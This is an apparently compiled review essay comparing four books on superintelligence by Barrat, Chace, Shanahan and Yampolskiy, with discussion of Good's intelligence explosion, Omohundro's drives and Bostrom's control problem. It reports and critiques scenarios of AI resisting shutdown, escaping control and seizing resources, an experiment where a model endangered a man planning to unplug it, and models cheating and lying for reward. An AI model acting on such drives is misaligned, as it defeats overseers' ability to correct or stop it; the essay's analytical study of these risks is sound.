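# Four books on superintelligence and machine control, 2013 to 2015: Barrat, Chace, Shanahan and Yampolskiy

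## The four books and the debate they entered

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Between 2013 and 2015 four authors published books on the subject: James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Calum Chace's *Surviving AI*, Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* and Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence*. All four ask whether people could build such a machine, what would follow if they did, and whether anyone could control it. Readers have compared their books with those of two better-known writers on the subject, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom.

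### The books and their authors

Before writing *Our Final Invention*, Barrat spent two decades making documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS, including *The Gospel of Judas* and *Herod's Lost Tomb*, according to Macmillan Speakers. Thomas Dunne Books, a New York trade imprint, released the book on 1 October 2013, and the New York Journal of Books lists it at 336 pages. It is for general readers and, according to the publisher's description, profiles technologists, industry watchdogs and AI systems.

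The other three books came out close together, almost two years later. Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, published *The Technological Singularity* with MIT Press on 7 August 2015. It is part of the Essential Knowledge series of short primers, and the pocket-sized paperback has 272 pages. Shanahan told Imperial College that he hoped to reach "anyone with a basic understanding of computers", from science students to members of the public interested in AI. He had begun writing about two years earlier, when few people, even among AI researchers, knew the basic arguments.

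Chace spent 30 years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive before leaving in 2012 to write, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Calum Chace, MBA*. He founded a company called 3Cs, and Three Cs published his 186-page *Surviving AI* (2015), so the book is self-published. He launched it in September 2015, during a week of BBC programmes on intelligent machines in which Shanahan also appeared. The book is for newcomers, and John Danaher, an academic who endorsed it on its website, placed it between specialists such as Bostrom and the popular press.

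Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had worked mainly on behavioural biometrics (recognising people by how they act), digital forensics and games. CRC Press published his *Artificial Superintelligence* under its Chapman & Hall imprint. The book's copyright date is 2016, but reviewers were already writing about it in early September 2015. It has 228 pages and ten chapters, each with its own reference list. *CHOICE*, a review journal for academic libraries, recommended it to advanced undergraduates, researchers and practitioners.

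### The ideas the four books share

The AI systems of the time were narrow. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch contrasted such programs with an ordinary person, who can drive a car, hold a conversation on almost any topic, serve on a jury and plan for retirement. Human-level AI means a machine that can do the same range of intellectual work as a person. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as the emerging term for the same thing.

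The step from human-level AI to superintelligence rests on an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. It appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most authors date to 1965. Good's word for a superintelligence was "ultraintelligent machine", and his reasoning runs as follows:

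1. Suppose that a machine far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work.
3. The machine can therefore design machines better than any that people could design, and better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can the successor's successor.
5. Machine intelligence then rises rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

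Good called this rise an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself in ways that also make it better at further improvement. The argument depends most on its third step. A machine may be a better engineer than its makers and still fail to build anything better than itself, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but he gave no estimate in his short passage of how fast the difficulty grows, and much of the later dispute is about that rate.

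Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", the phrase that Barrat's title echoes. The sentence goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a published extract from his book, Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually drop this condition. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good feared nuclear war and pollution and hoped machines would rescue us, but he later changed his mind about that hope.

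"Technological singularity" is a looser term, used here for the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes human life in ways no one can foresee. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as another name for Good's explosion and trace it to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, writing in 1993, and to Kurzweil. But a singularity is an event, and it might come about through something other than the mechanism Good described, such as the biological enhancement of human brains.

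The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one reason why a superintelligence would be dangerous in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper that appeared in the proceedings of a 2008 conference. In his talk there, later transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system is programmed. Some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. Omohundro called these aims drives (they are now usually called instrumental goals) and argued that a powerful system will pursue them unless its designers deliberately counteract the tendency.

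His example is a robot built only to win at chess. Better software would help it win more games for the rest of its working life, so it has a reason to improve itself. A future version with a different goal might not play chess at all, so it also has a reason to protect its current goal from change. It can't win without power, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Extra computers and energy would let it play more and better chess, and a goal of only winning gives it no reason to consider the people who owned the computers.

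Omohundro's argument applies most directly to a machine with one stable, clearly represented goal, and he gave a reason to expect machines to move towards that form. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and petrol. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and a system without them behaves as though it maximises a single measure of value. He also allowed exceptions, such as a machine that might gain by adding a taste for revenge to its goals and letting rivals know, since the threat would deter attack. He was reasoning about machines that nobody had yet built, and no experiments supported the argument.

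Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It answers the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that winning chess games at any cost is a foolish aim. Intelligence in this sense is skill at achieving goals, and that skill does not determine which goals to have. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, gives the example of a mind as able as Einstein's whose sole aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of its life. That would be very strange in a human being, but it involves no contradiction. The thesis establishes only that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. It becomes worrying in combination with Omohundro's drives, because even a machine that only wants to count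 grass has a reason to keep itself running and to stop people from removing the grass.

### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He argued that technological progress is exponential because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He charted how much computation a fixed sum of money had bought through the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and extended the curve. He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, helped by detailed knowledge of how the brain works. He dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He thought people would keep up by merging with the machines, partly through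 microscopic robots in the brain. The book is hopeful, though it has a chapter on the dangers, and Barrat's publisher advertised *Our Final Invention* (2013) as "the dark side" of Kurzweil's vision.

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014, after Barrat's book and before the other three. He first compared routes to superintelligence, including genetic selection and whole brain emulation (copying a brain's structure in detail and running it as a computer simulation), and judged AI the most plausible. He then defined the speed of improvement as the effort put into making a system more intelligent, divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement speeds up the next, and the rise from human level to far beyond it might take days. A single project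 could then get so far ahead that its machine's goals, whatever they were, would prevail across the world. Since almost any goal leads to the instrumental goals, Bostrom argued that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophe. His remedy was to solve the control problem, his term for how to engineer a superintelligence so that the results are safe and good for humanity, before the machine exists. He spent much of the book examining proposed solutions and finding faults in them. Near the end he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", a line The New Yorker quoted in its profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*.

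Bostrom was cautious about dates. His slides for a talk called *The Road Ahead* combined the answers of four groups of experts, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, an even chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. His critics mostly disputed how fast AI would improve, and Brundage collects three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills with no single place to improve it, so one project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up, which weakens the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suggested that growing complexity might limit AI, perhaps in the same way that it limits human brains. Hanson's and Grace's points bear on how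 quickly a superintelligence would appear and how many rivals it would have. They don't refute the argument about goals, though slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct a mistake. Bengio's objection is more fundamental, because the limit he describes might prevent superintelligence altogether.

### A small field and two years of attention

Very few people worked on these questions when Barrat's book came out. The two main centres were Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in 2000. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that it had five full-time staff at the end of that year, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Its five workshops that year drew 35 participants, including three academics at assistant professor level or above. Another instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*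 (2014) lists more than 100 hours of comments on drafts of Bostrom's book and two papers that Yampolskiy had written with people connected to the institute. The authors in this small circle knew one another's work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, endorsed both Barrat's book and Chace's, and Chace endorsed Yampolskiy's.

Money was just as scarce. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at the two institutes. The estimate covers only organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligence, and leaves out ordinary computer science that might turn out to help. Bostrom told The Register (2015) that more research on the control problem seemed the most useful step. He said world peace would help too, but it was harder to see what three more people or another million dollars could do for it.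 A million dollars was more than half of the field's estimated spending in 2014. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, while a commenter who remembered 2015 doubted that there had been more than 30 then.

Public attention grew much faster than the field did. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and in March 2015 Bill Gates strongly recommended Bostrom's book. The Financial Times reported both, along with the view of an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's who would not rank runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest threats to humanity and called it a problem for the second half of the century.

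In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and other experts to a conference in Puerto Rico. Few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before then, according to Conn's *2015* (2015), the institute's own review of the year, and by the end of the conference nearly everyone present had signed an open letter. Shanahan, Bostrom and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind signed it, and the Future of Humanity Institute later counted more than 5,000 signatures. These signatures are weak evidence of agreement with Bostrom. The letter, reproduced by the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so a researcher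 who thought Good's intelligence explosion impossible could have signed it.

The conference also brought in a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute awarded $7 million to 37 of them. In September Shanahan joined Bostrom and others in London to discuss AI safety before an audience that included many members of parliament. In December Musk and others founded OpenAI. AI Impacts estimates that spending on AI safety that year was only about $3.3 million, assuming that the grant winners did not start spending their awards until 2016.

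## James Barrat's Our Final Invention: the case for alarm

*Our Final Invention* opens with a story about a machine whose makers call it the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and rewrites the parts of its own program that handle learning, problem solving and decision making. It also finds and fixes its own errors and measures itself against a catalogue of IQ tests. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. It has already absorbed a vast store of human knowledge from the internet, but its makers, expecting an intelligence explosion, have since disconnected it. They watch on a terminal as it passes human level, then ten times that, then a hundred. In two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. Barrat spends the rest of the chapter on what such a machine would do, outlining much of the book's later argument.

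### Two days to superintelligence

A gain of 3% per rewrite compounds like interest on a loan. After *n* rewrites the machine is 1.03ⁿ times as intelligent as it was at the start. For a thousandfold rise,

1.03ⁿ = 1,000, so n = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.03 ≈ 234.

Two days contain 2,880 minutes, so the machine has to finish a rewrite about every 12 minutes. That fits the remark that each one takes "just minutes". The stages in between follow from the same rate:

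| Intelligence, compared with a person | Rewrites since human level | Time since human level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 23 to 24 | just under 5 hours |
| 10 times | 78 | 16 hours |
| 100 times | 156 | 32 hours |
| 1,000 times | 234 | 48 hours |

The numbers are consistent, but they depend on large assumptions. The last rewrite has to bring the same percentage gain as the first, although by then the machine has made 233 improvements and has presumably used up the easy ones. If each gain were instead 1% smaller than the one before it (3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94%), the machine would level off at about 20 times its starting intelligence. The chapter gives no reason for the figure of 3%, or for expecting it to hold. Each rewrite must also take no longer than the one before, though a more complicated program would normally take longer to test.

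The sum also treats intelligence as a single quantity, like weight, that a machine can have a thousand times more of. IQ tests don't measure anything of that kind. They rank people against one another, so a score of 150 does not mean half as much intelligence again as a score of 100, and the Busy Child's catalogue of tests would become useless soon after it got every answer right. Mental skills also vary separately. Notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, point out that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would in practice be far better than a person at many of them. AI has in fact developed unevenly. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes AI as having already automated mathematics while only starting to automate AI research. (Paul Christiano is one of the inventors of the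 method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible.)

The hardware figures are odd too. The supercomputer runs at 36.8 petaflops (36.8 million billion calculations a second), which Barrat puts at about twice the speed of a human brain. A little later, it solves problems billions or even trillions of times faster than a person can. Any pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic, but a gap that large in general thinking would have to come almost entirely from better programming, because the makers have cut the machine off from every other computer.

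None of this refutes Good's argument, which includes neither the 3% figure nor a deadline. Speed matters because the makers in the story lose by having no time to react. If the same climb took ten years, people could notice trouble and change course. The forecasts of late 2026 fall somewhere between the two. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI takes over AI research, and the blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. But the process now under way looks little like the Busy Child. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and a large improvement usually requires running many experiments and then training a new version, which can take weeks or months on thousands of chips. That could still produce an explosion, though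 hardly one that takes only two days.

### Drives and indifference

Barrat fears such a machine because, following Omohundro, he expects it to have drives to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources. He adds that the Busy Child will act on them "once it is self-aware", a condition that Omohundro's argument does not need. By self-awareness he means only that the machine has some record of its own strengths and weaknesses, which it must have to improve itself. His argument does not depend on machines having feelings, and in a television interview, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), he told a listener that it does not matter whether computers are sentient.

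The drives also support one of the chapter's better arguments, which is about timing. The Busy Child's makers never gave it any concern for people, because it seemed harmless when it was only as clever as a cockroach or a rat. By the time they think of adding some, the machine has a reason to protect the goals it already has. Barrat concludes that developers must settle how a machine will treat people before they build anything that could become superintelligent. Most of the doubts about the two-day timetable don't affect this conclusion. A slower rise would give the makers more chances to correct the machine, but they would still have to do so before it could resist.

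Barrat says the machine would not hate anyone. People get angry at hurricanes, he writes, but a hurricane isn't trying to kill us. Expecting a superintelligence to love us would be just as irrational. Humans evolved in conditions that rewarded empathy, but a machine has no such history and will not feel grateful to its makers unless someone programs it to. He compares this to how people treat field mice. We share about 90% of our DNA with them and bear them no ill will, but we plough up their nests without a thought.

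The comparison with field mice supports the claim that an indifferent superintelligence would harm people who were in its way. It does not show that everyone would be in its way, since field mice are not extinct. To show that, Barrat needs the further claim that the machine would have a use for all the matter on Earth, including our bodies.

Barrat thinks a short list of rules would not help much. The best-known list is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot on Mercury (Barrat misplaces it on Mars) is sent to fetch something from a spot that would damage it. It gets stuck between obeying the order and protecting itself, and walks in circles until the engineers risk their lives to rescue it. Asimov used contradictions between the laws to create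 his plots. Words such as "injure" and "human" are also too vague to program, especially once people start putting machines into their own bodies.

Barrat then argues that the machine would eventually escape its makers' control, since they would have to stop every attempt.

Barrat warns readers against anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human motives to nonhuman things, but then asks them to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. He also says that any behaviour we can propose for a superintelligence may be as likely as any other, a few pages after saying that theorists can work out its basic drives. This second conflict is easier to resolve. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict who will win, and Barrat could similarly say that a machine's instrumental goals are foreseeable while its methods are not. The prison image is harder to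 defend because it makes the danger vivid by giving the machine a prisoner's longing for freedom, the kind of motive he tells readers to leave out.

In 2013 the drives were pure theory. Barrat said in his WXXI interview that Omohundro had proved them mathematically, and that experiments by Anthropic and others had since shown that AI systems have all of them. The mathematics is about an ideal agent with perfectly consistent preferences, so it can't establish how closely any real machine resembles one. The experiments do count as evidence. In one that Barrat described, a model arranged for a man who planned to unplug it to be left without oxygen. The man was fictional, and Barrat himself called it a toy case. Such a test can show that a model will sometimes act to prevent its own shutdown in a situation that researchers have designed to encourage this, but it gives little idea of how often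 that would happen in ordinary use.

Christiano traces the danger to training, which rewards models for high scores. The models therefore come to pursue high scores, and they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Omohundro took the machine's goal as given, whereas Christiano explains how training can instil a goal that the developers never chose. His account fits current systems better, but Barrat's worry about a machine with the wrong goals still applies.

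### The replicator figure

In the chapter's scenario, the superintelligence wipes out humanity with nanotechnology. It obtains self-copying assemblers, hypothetical machines smaller than a living cell that build things atom by atom. They turn everything they reach into material the superintelligence can use, and the waste heat burns up the biosphere. To show how fast this would happen, Barrat starts with one assembler that copies itself in a minute and a half. Every copy makes further copies, and he writes that after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion.

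That is wrong. Ten hours at a minute and a half per copy allows 400 doublings, and 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His figure of 68 billion is 2³⁶, which his replicators would reach in 54 minutes.

The figure matches a passage in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of assemblers. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms and places a million a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or "a bit over fifteen minutes". Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which gives 36 doublings and just over 68 billion replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes a design that takes slightly less than 15 minutes per copy and, by the same arithmetic, reaches trillions in little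 more than ten hours. Fifteen minutes most likely became one and a half somewhere between Drexler's book and Barrat's.

His next figure, that the replicators would outweigh the Earth near the end of two days, also fits the slower rate. If each replicator consists of a billion carbon atoms, matching the Earth's mass takes about 138 doublings, which would take 38 hours at Drexler's rate and about three and a half hours at Barrat's.

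The slip does not weaken the argument, because destroying the planet in 38 hours would be nearly as bad as destroying it in three and a half. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), a review by a programmer who started in the 1960s, found "a few goofs" in the book but nothing that invalidated its case. One was a reference to Newton's second law of thermodynamics (Newton's second law is about force and motion).

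A more serious problem is that the doubling continues without limit in both calculations. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals that supply its parts, whereas Barrat's would have to get every atom it needs from rock, soil and seawater, and find the energy to rearrange them. Such a machine may also be impossible to build. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a long public dispute with Drexler that basic physical principles rule it out.

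When a listener to his WXXI interview asked how AI would destroy civilisation, Barrat described a route that needs no nanotechnology. He said that losing the electricity grid would end refrigeration and with it much of the food supply. Another listener asked why a machine that resists being turned off would cut the power. Barrat replied that it would black out some other region, or would first secure another source of energy, and that something a thousand times more intelligent than us was bound to find one. He may be right, but the same reply would answer any objection, and he relies on it heavily whenever a scenario has a gap.

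### Black boxes and rivals

Two of the book's warnings hold up better than the Busy Child does, partly because neither depends on how fast a machine improves.

Barrat discusses neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain in which many simple units pass signals along connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network gives the right answers. Engineers can read off every strength and signal, but Barrat says that nobody understands what happens between the input and the output. He calls such systems "black boxes" and concludes that no one can ever predict their output or verify that they are safe.

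The first conclusion is too strong. Someone who has tested a network on a million examples can predict quite well how often it will be right on similar ones. But testing can't guarantee how the network will behave in situations unlike the tests, and the second conclusion depends only on that limit. In 2013 Barrat expected neural networks to "play a big role" in human-level AI. That was a good prediction, since the large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Researchers have only partly worked out what goes on inside them.

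The black box fits badly with the book's opening story, however. The Busy Child improves itself by reading and rewriting its own program, so it must understand how it works. A machine made of a network that nobody understands might be no better at editing itself than its makers are, at least at first. It could still help design and train a successor, but only as fast as experiments and training runs allowed. Barrat does not say which kind of machine he has in mind, and he combines the opacity of the network with a fast explosion that is easier to believe of a machine that understands its own program.

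His other warning is about competition. The first machine able to improve itself would gain a lead that no rival could close, so every government and company has reason to hurry and to fear that the others are hurrying too. Barrat writes that whoever controls a superintelligence controls the world, but he doubts that anyone could control it. He compares AI with nuclear fission, which can power cities or destroy them, and likens 2013 to the 1930s, before most people could imagine the atomic bomb. He reports that at least 56 countries had battlefield robots or were developing them. A treaty would be hard to rely on, since neither side could be sure what the other had built.

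The book names some of the organisations working on human-level AI: Google, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and a handful of small firms such as Cycorp, Novamente, Numenta, Vicarious and Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems. Barrat told WXXI that his biggest mistake was thinking that a body like the National Security Agency, with its secret budget of (by his account) $50 billion, would get to human-level AI before private companies did. Most of the companies now in the lead did not exist when he was writing, but the race has otherwise gone much as he described it.

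### The interviews and Good's change of mind

Barrat came to AI as a film-maker and worked by interviewing people. In 2000 he was working on a film about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, records that Barrat interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for the film, and that the conversation with Clarke transformed his view of AI. Clarke told him that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and that anything more intelligent would steer it instead.

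Barrat told WXXI that he set out around 2009 to write a more celebratory book, about the internet as a kind of giant brain. Then he noticed that AI experts would lecture about their work for three quarters of an hour and mention only in the last few minutes that it might destroy us. He remembered calling this the "five-minute problem", though the book has a chapter called "The Two-Minute Problem". He says that most of the ideas in the book came from others, above all Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

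Interviews show what experts believe and how they talk, and Barrat's observation about the lectures is something a good interviewer would notice. But interviews are a poor way to find out whether the experts are right. Although Clarke had thought about intelligent machines for decades, his remark is an analogy with the place of human beings among the animals, and Barrat's years of repeating it don't make it stronger evidence.

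After I. J. Good died in 2009 at the age of 92, Barrat drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught statistics since 1967, to ask Good's friends how he had arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had already given part of the answer in a 1996 interview with a former pupil, when he said that neural networks had moved him to write his paper on the idea. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns, and he thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Barrat suspects that the Second World War mattered as well, because Good had seen computing machines help to defeat Germany and may have hoped that better ones could deal with the dangers of the 1960s. He admits that there is no direct link between Good's wartime experience and the idea.

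Barrat had always thought of Good as an optimist like Kurzweil. Then Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and looked after his papers for the rest of his life, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. She could not remember when until the last day of Barrat's visit. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one and handed it in, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks Pendleton was probably the only person who knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy, which he read in his car before driving home.

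Good wrote the biography in the third person. In it he quotes the opening of his 1965 paper, which said that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and says "we are lemmings". He adds that people will probably build the machine in their own image.

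These are a few sentences in a playful document, and they give one reason without a worked-out argument. Good is firm that the machines will take over but only suspects that extinction will follow. Barrat blurs this in his opening chapter when he writes that Good "concluded" that superintelligence was our greatest threat. The find is still valuable as history, because anyone who cites Good as a believer in salvation by machine now has to deal with what he wrote 33 years later. Good's reason was rivalry between nations, which Barrat had reached independently in his book.

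Only some later writers mention Good's change of mind. A New Statesman essay (2023) puts the 1998 lines right after the famous paragraph about the last invention, as proof that Good had "radically altered his stance". A Roanoke College course page lists them among quotations from the book but attributes Good's words to Barrat. Others still quote only the 1965 sentence. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) presents it as Good's "bold thesis" and doesn't mention that he changed his mind.

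### The second book

Barrat returned to the subject with *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, which St. Martin's published in September 2025. The title comes from Good, and three of the thirteen chapters on the contents page are about Good's idea (Barrat, 2025). The 2013 book had separate chapters on the four basic drives and on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. The new one instead has chapters on how generative AI works, its errors and legal troubles, and the alignment problem, the usual name now for the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want.

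*How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat's five-point summary of his second book, repeats Good's feedback loop, Clarke's remark and the black box. It adds material about systems that readers have used themselves: chatbots that invent academic studies, with a plausible author and volume number, and models that pick up skills, such as translation, that nobody programmed into them. In the second book Barrat can start from readers' own experience, an advantage he lacked in 2013, when he had to ask them to worry about a machine that did not exist.

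Some of Barrat's examples have aged quickly. He writes that a superintelligence told to eliminate cancer might eliminate people, and adds that AI has never demonstrated common sense. Current language models easily understand what such a request means. A better understanding of instructions would not prevent the cheating that Christiano describes, which is a different kind of failure.

The Busy Child was a thousand times more intelligent than a person. A superintelligence is now usually said to be a million times more intelligent, with no better explanation of what the number measures. The predicted pace, however, has slowed. On WXXI Barrat said that a machine at human level would go on to double its intelligence every few days or months. At one doubling a month, the thousandfold rise that took the Busy Child two days would take ten months, which is still fast but would give people time to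 see it happening.

The largest change is in Barrat's mood. In 2013 he called catastrophe likely unless people began to prepare very carefully. In his new book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, he writes that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". Publishers Weekly quoted that line, complained that he includes few alternative views, and concluded that the book "frightens more than it convinces". Kirkus Reviews liked it much better, calling it gripping, praising its plentiful notes and pointing out that he grants AI's benefits in medicine, robotics and research. Kirkus also describes the race as he now sees it, between OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of the four, only Google appears in the list in the 2013 book's opening chapter.

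Even so, Barrat told WXXI that he would unplug AI until researchers understand it, fund safety research on the scale of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, and set up inspectors with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A listener objected that China and Russia would carry on regardless, and that intelligence services would do so even if every country signed a treaty. Good had given much the same reason in 1998 for thinking the machines could not be stopped. Barrat answered that he hopes China wants to survive too, and that he expects both countries to cooperate once they are frightened enough.

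## Calum Chace's Surviving AI: a general survey of promise and peril

Chace wrote *Surviving AI* to survey the whole subject, including the benefits, while Barrat wrote to warn people. Chace also warns that, even without superintelligence, machines may come to do most of the work that people now do for money. He calls this the economic singularity and has since spent much of his career on it.

### From Siri to superintelligence

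The book has nine chapters in four parts, which cover narrow AI, human-level AI, superintelligence and "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals are safe for people. In *New book Surviving AI review copies available*, Chace promised a brief history of the science, then the benefits and risks of the near future, and then the question of human-level AI.

Chace begins with AI that readers already used in 2015, such as Apple's assistant Siri and the programs that allocate hospital beds or predict what supermarket customers will buy. He illustrates how narrow such systems were with a program that had to forget snakes and ladders before it could learn Ludo. He judged deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large amounts of data, the most successful form of machine learning so far. That judgment has held up well, since today's language models came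 out of deep learning, and a single one can translate, write software and explain the rules of both games.

Chace illustrates the near-term benefits with a short story about a day in the life of a woman called Julia. Her digital assistant wakes her at the best point in her sleep cycle and coaches her on her body language during a meeting, and a drone delivers groceries to the boot of her parked car. The near-term harms he discusses are unemployment and killer robots.

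Chace thinks human-level AI can "probably" be built, mainly because the human brain exists. Evolution produced the brain from ordinary matter, slowly and without a goal, so science should eventually manage the same. He considers three objections: the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules), the theory that consciousness depends on quantum effects no computer can copy, and the belief in souls. All three concern whether a machine could have a mind, but a machine without one might still do all the work people do. Chace made a similar point about souls in November 2015, telling Roell in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence* that a machine cleverer than us might not care that it lacked one. The argument from the brain does not establish when human-level AI will arrive. Chace reports that some experts expect it within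 ten years and others not for centuries, and his own guess was the second half of this century.

He thought superintelligence would follow within weeks or months, partly because of the speed of computers. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second along a neuron and 200 million metres a second in a computer, so he says an emulated brain could run two million times faster than a real one. That ratio is at best a ceiling, because the computer also has to work out what every neuron does. In the interview with Roell he cited an estimate of 10²¹ operations a second for one brain at normal speed. Running two million times faster would take 2 × 10²⁷. The supercomputer in Barrat's story performs 3.7 × 10¹⁶, so it would take about 27,000 of them to match one brain at normal speed, and the first emulated brain might well think more slowly than we do.

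In discussing whether people would like the result, Chace contrasts optimists, who think that greater intelligence brings enlightenment and therefore benevolence, with pessimists such as Bostrom. He finds nobody's certainty convincing. Other things being equal, he thinks a bad outcome is more likely, because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions and a superintelligence might change those conditions for its own reasons. This argument assumes less than Barrat's, since it requires only a machine that alters the air, not one with a use for all the matter on Earth.

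Chace reports the range of expert opinion and argues that the next step does not depend on who is right. In *Superintelligence – a balanced approach*, an undated essay on his website, he says he is neither a neuroscientist nor a computer scientist, and asks what the world would lose by preparing for something that turned out to be centuries away. In 2015 preparation cost a few million dollars a year, so this was a good argument for funding safety research. It is a much weaker argument for expensive measures, such as halting AI research, because whether those are worthwhile depends on the odds, which Chace leaves open.

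### Two singularities

Chace takes the word "singularity" from physics, where the laws we know stop working at the centre of a black hole and nobody outside can see past its event horizon. He describes two kinds. Superintelligence brings about the technological singularity, which is the more familiar one. In the economic singularity, AI leaves most of us "unemployed, and indeed unemployable", a phrase from the book that ADP's *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018) quotes. In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) expected the economic singularity to come well before the technological one. He wrote that job losses had hardly begun but would come within three decades.

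The distinction is useful because the two events call for different remedies. A machine that does accountancy better than any accountant may be unable to design its own successor, and nobody needs to worry that it will try to preserve itself, but the accountants it replaces still need an income. Chace thought such job losses could lead to an economy of abundance where nobody has to work, or to a small elite that owns the machines and suppresses everyone else.

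He made the full argument a year later in a second book. Chace (2016), in *The Economic Singularity*, an article with the same title as the book, gives a short version, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Most people in rich countries work in services, where they earn their living by taking in information, through images and language, and passing it on.
2. Machines are catching up with people at these skills. By 2016 they were already better at recognising faces.
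3. Machines are improving at an exponential rate, and people are not.
4. Within a few decades machines will therefore do almost anything that people do for money, and do it better, faster and more cheaply.
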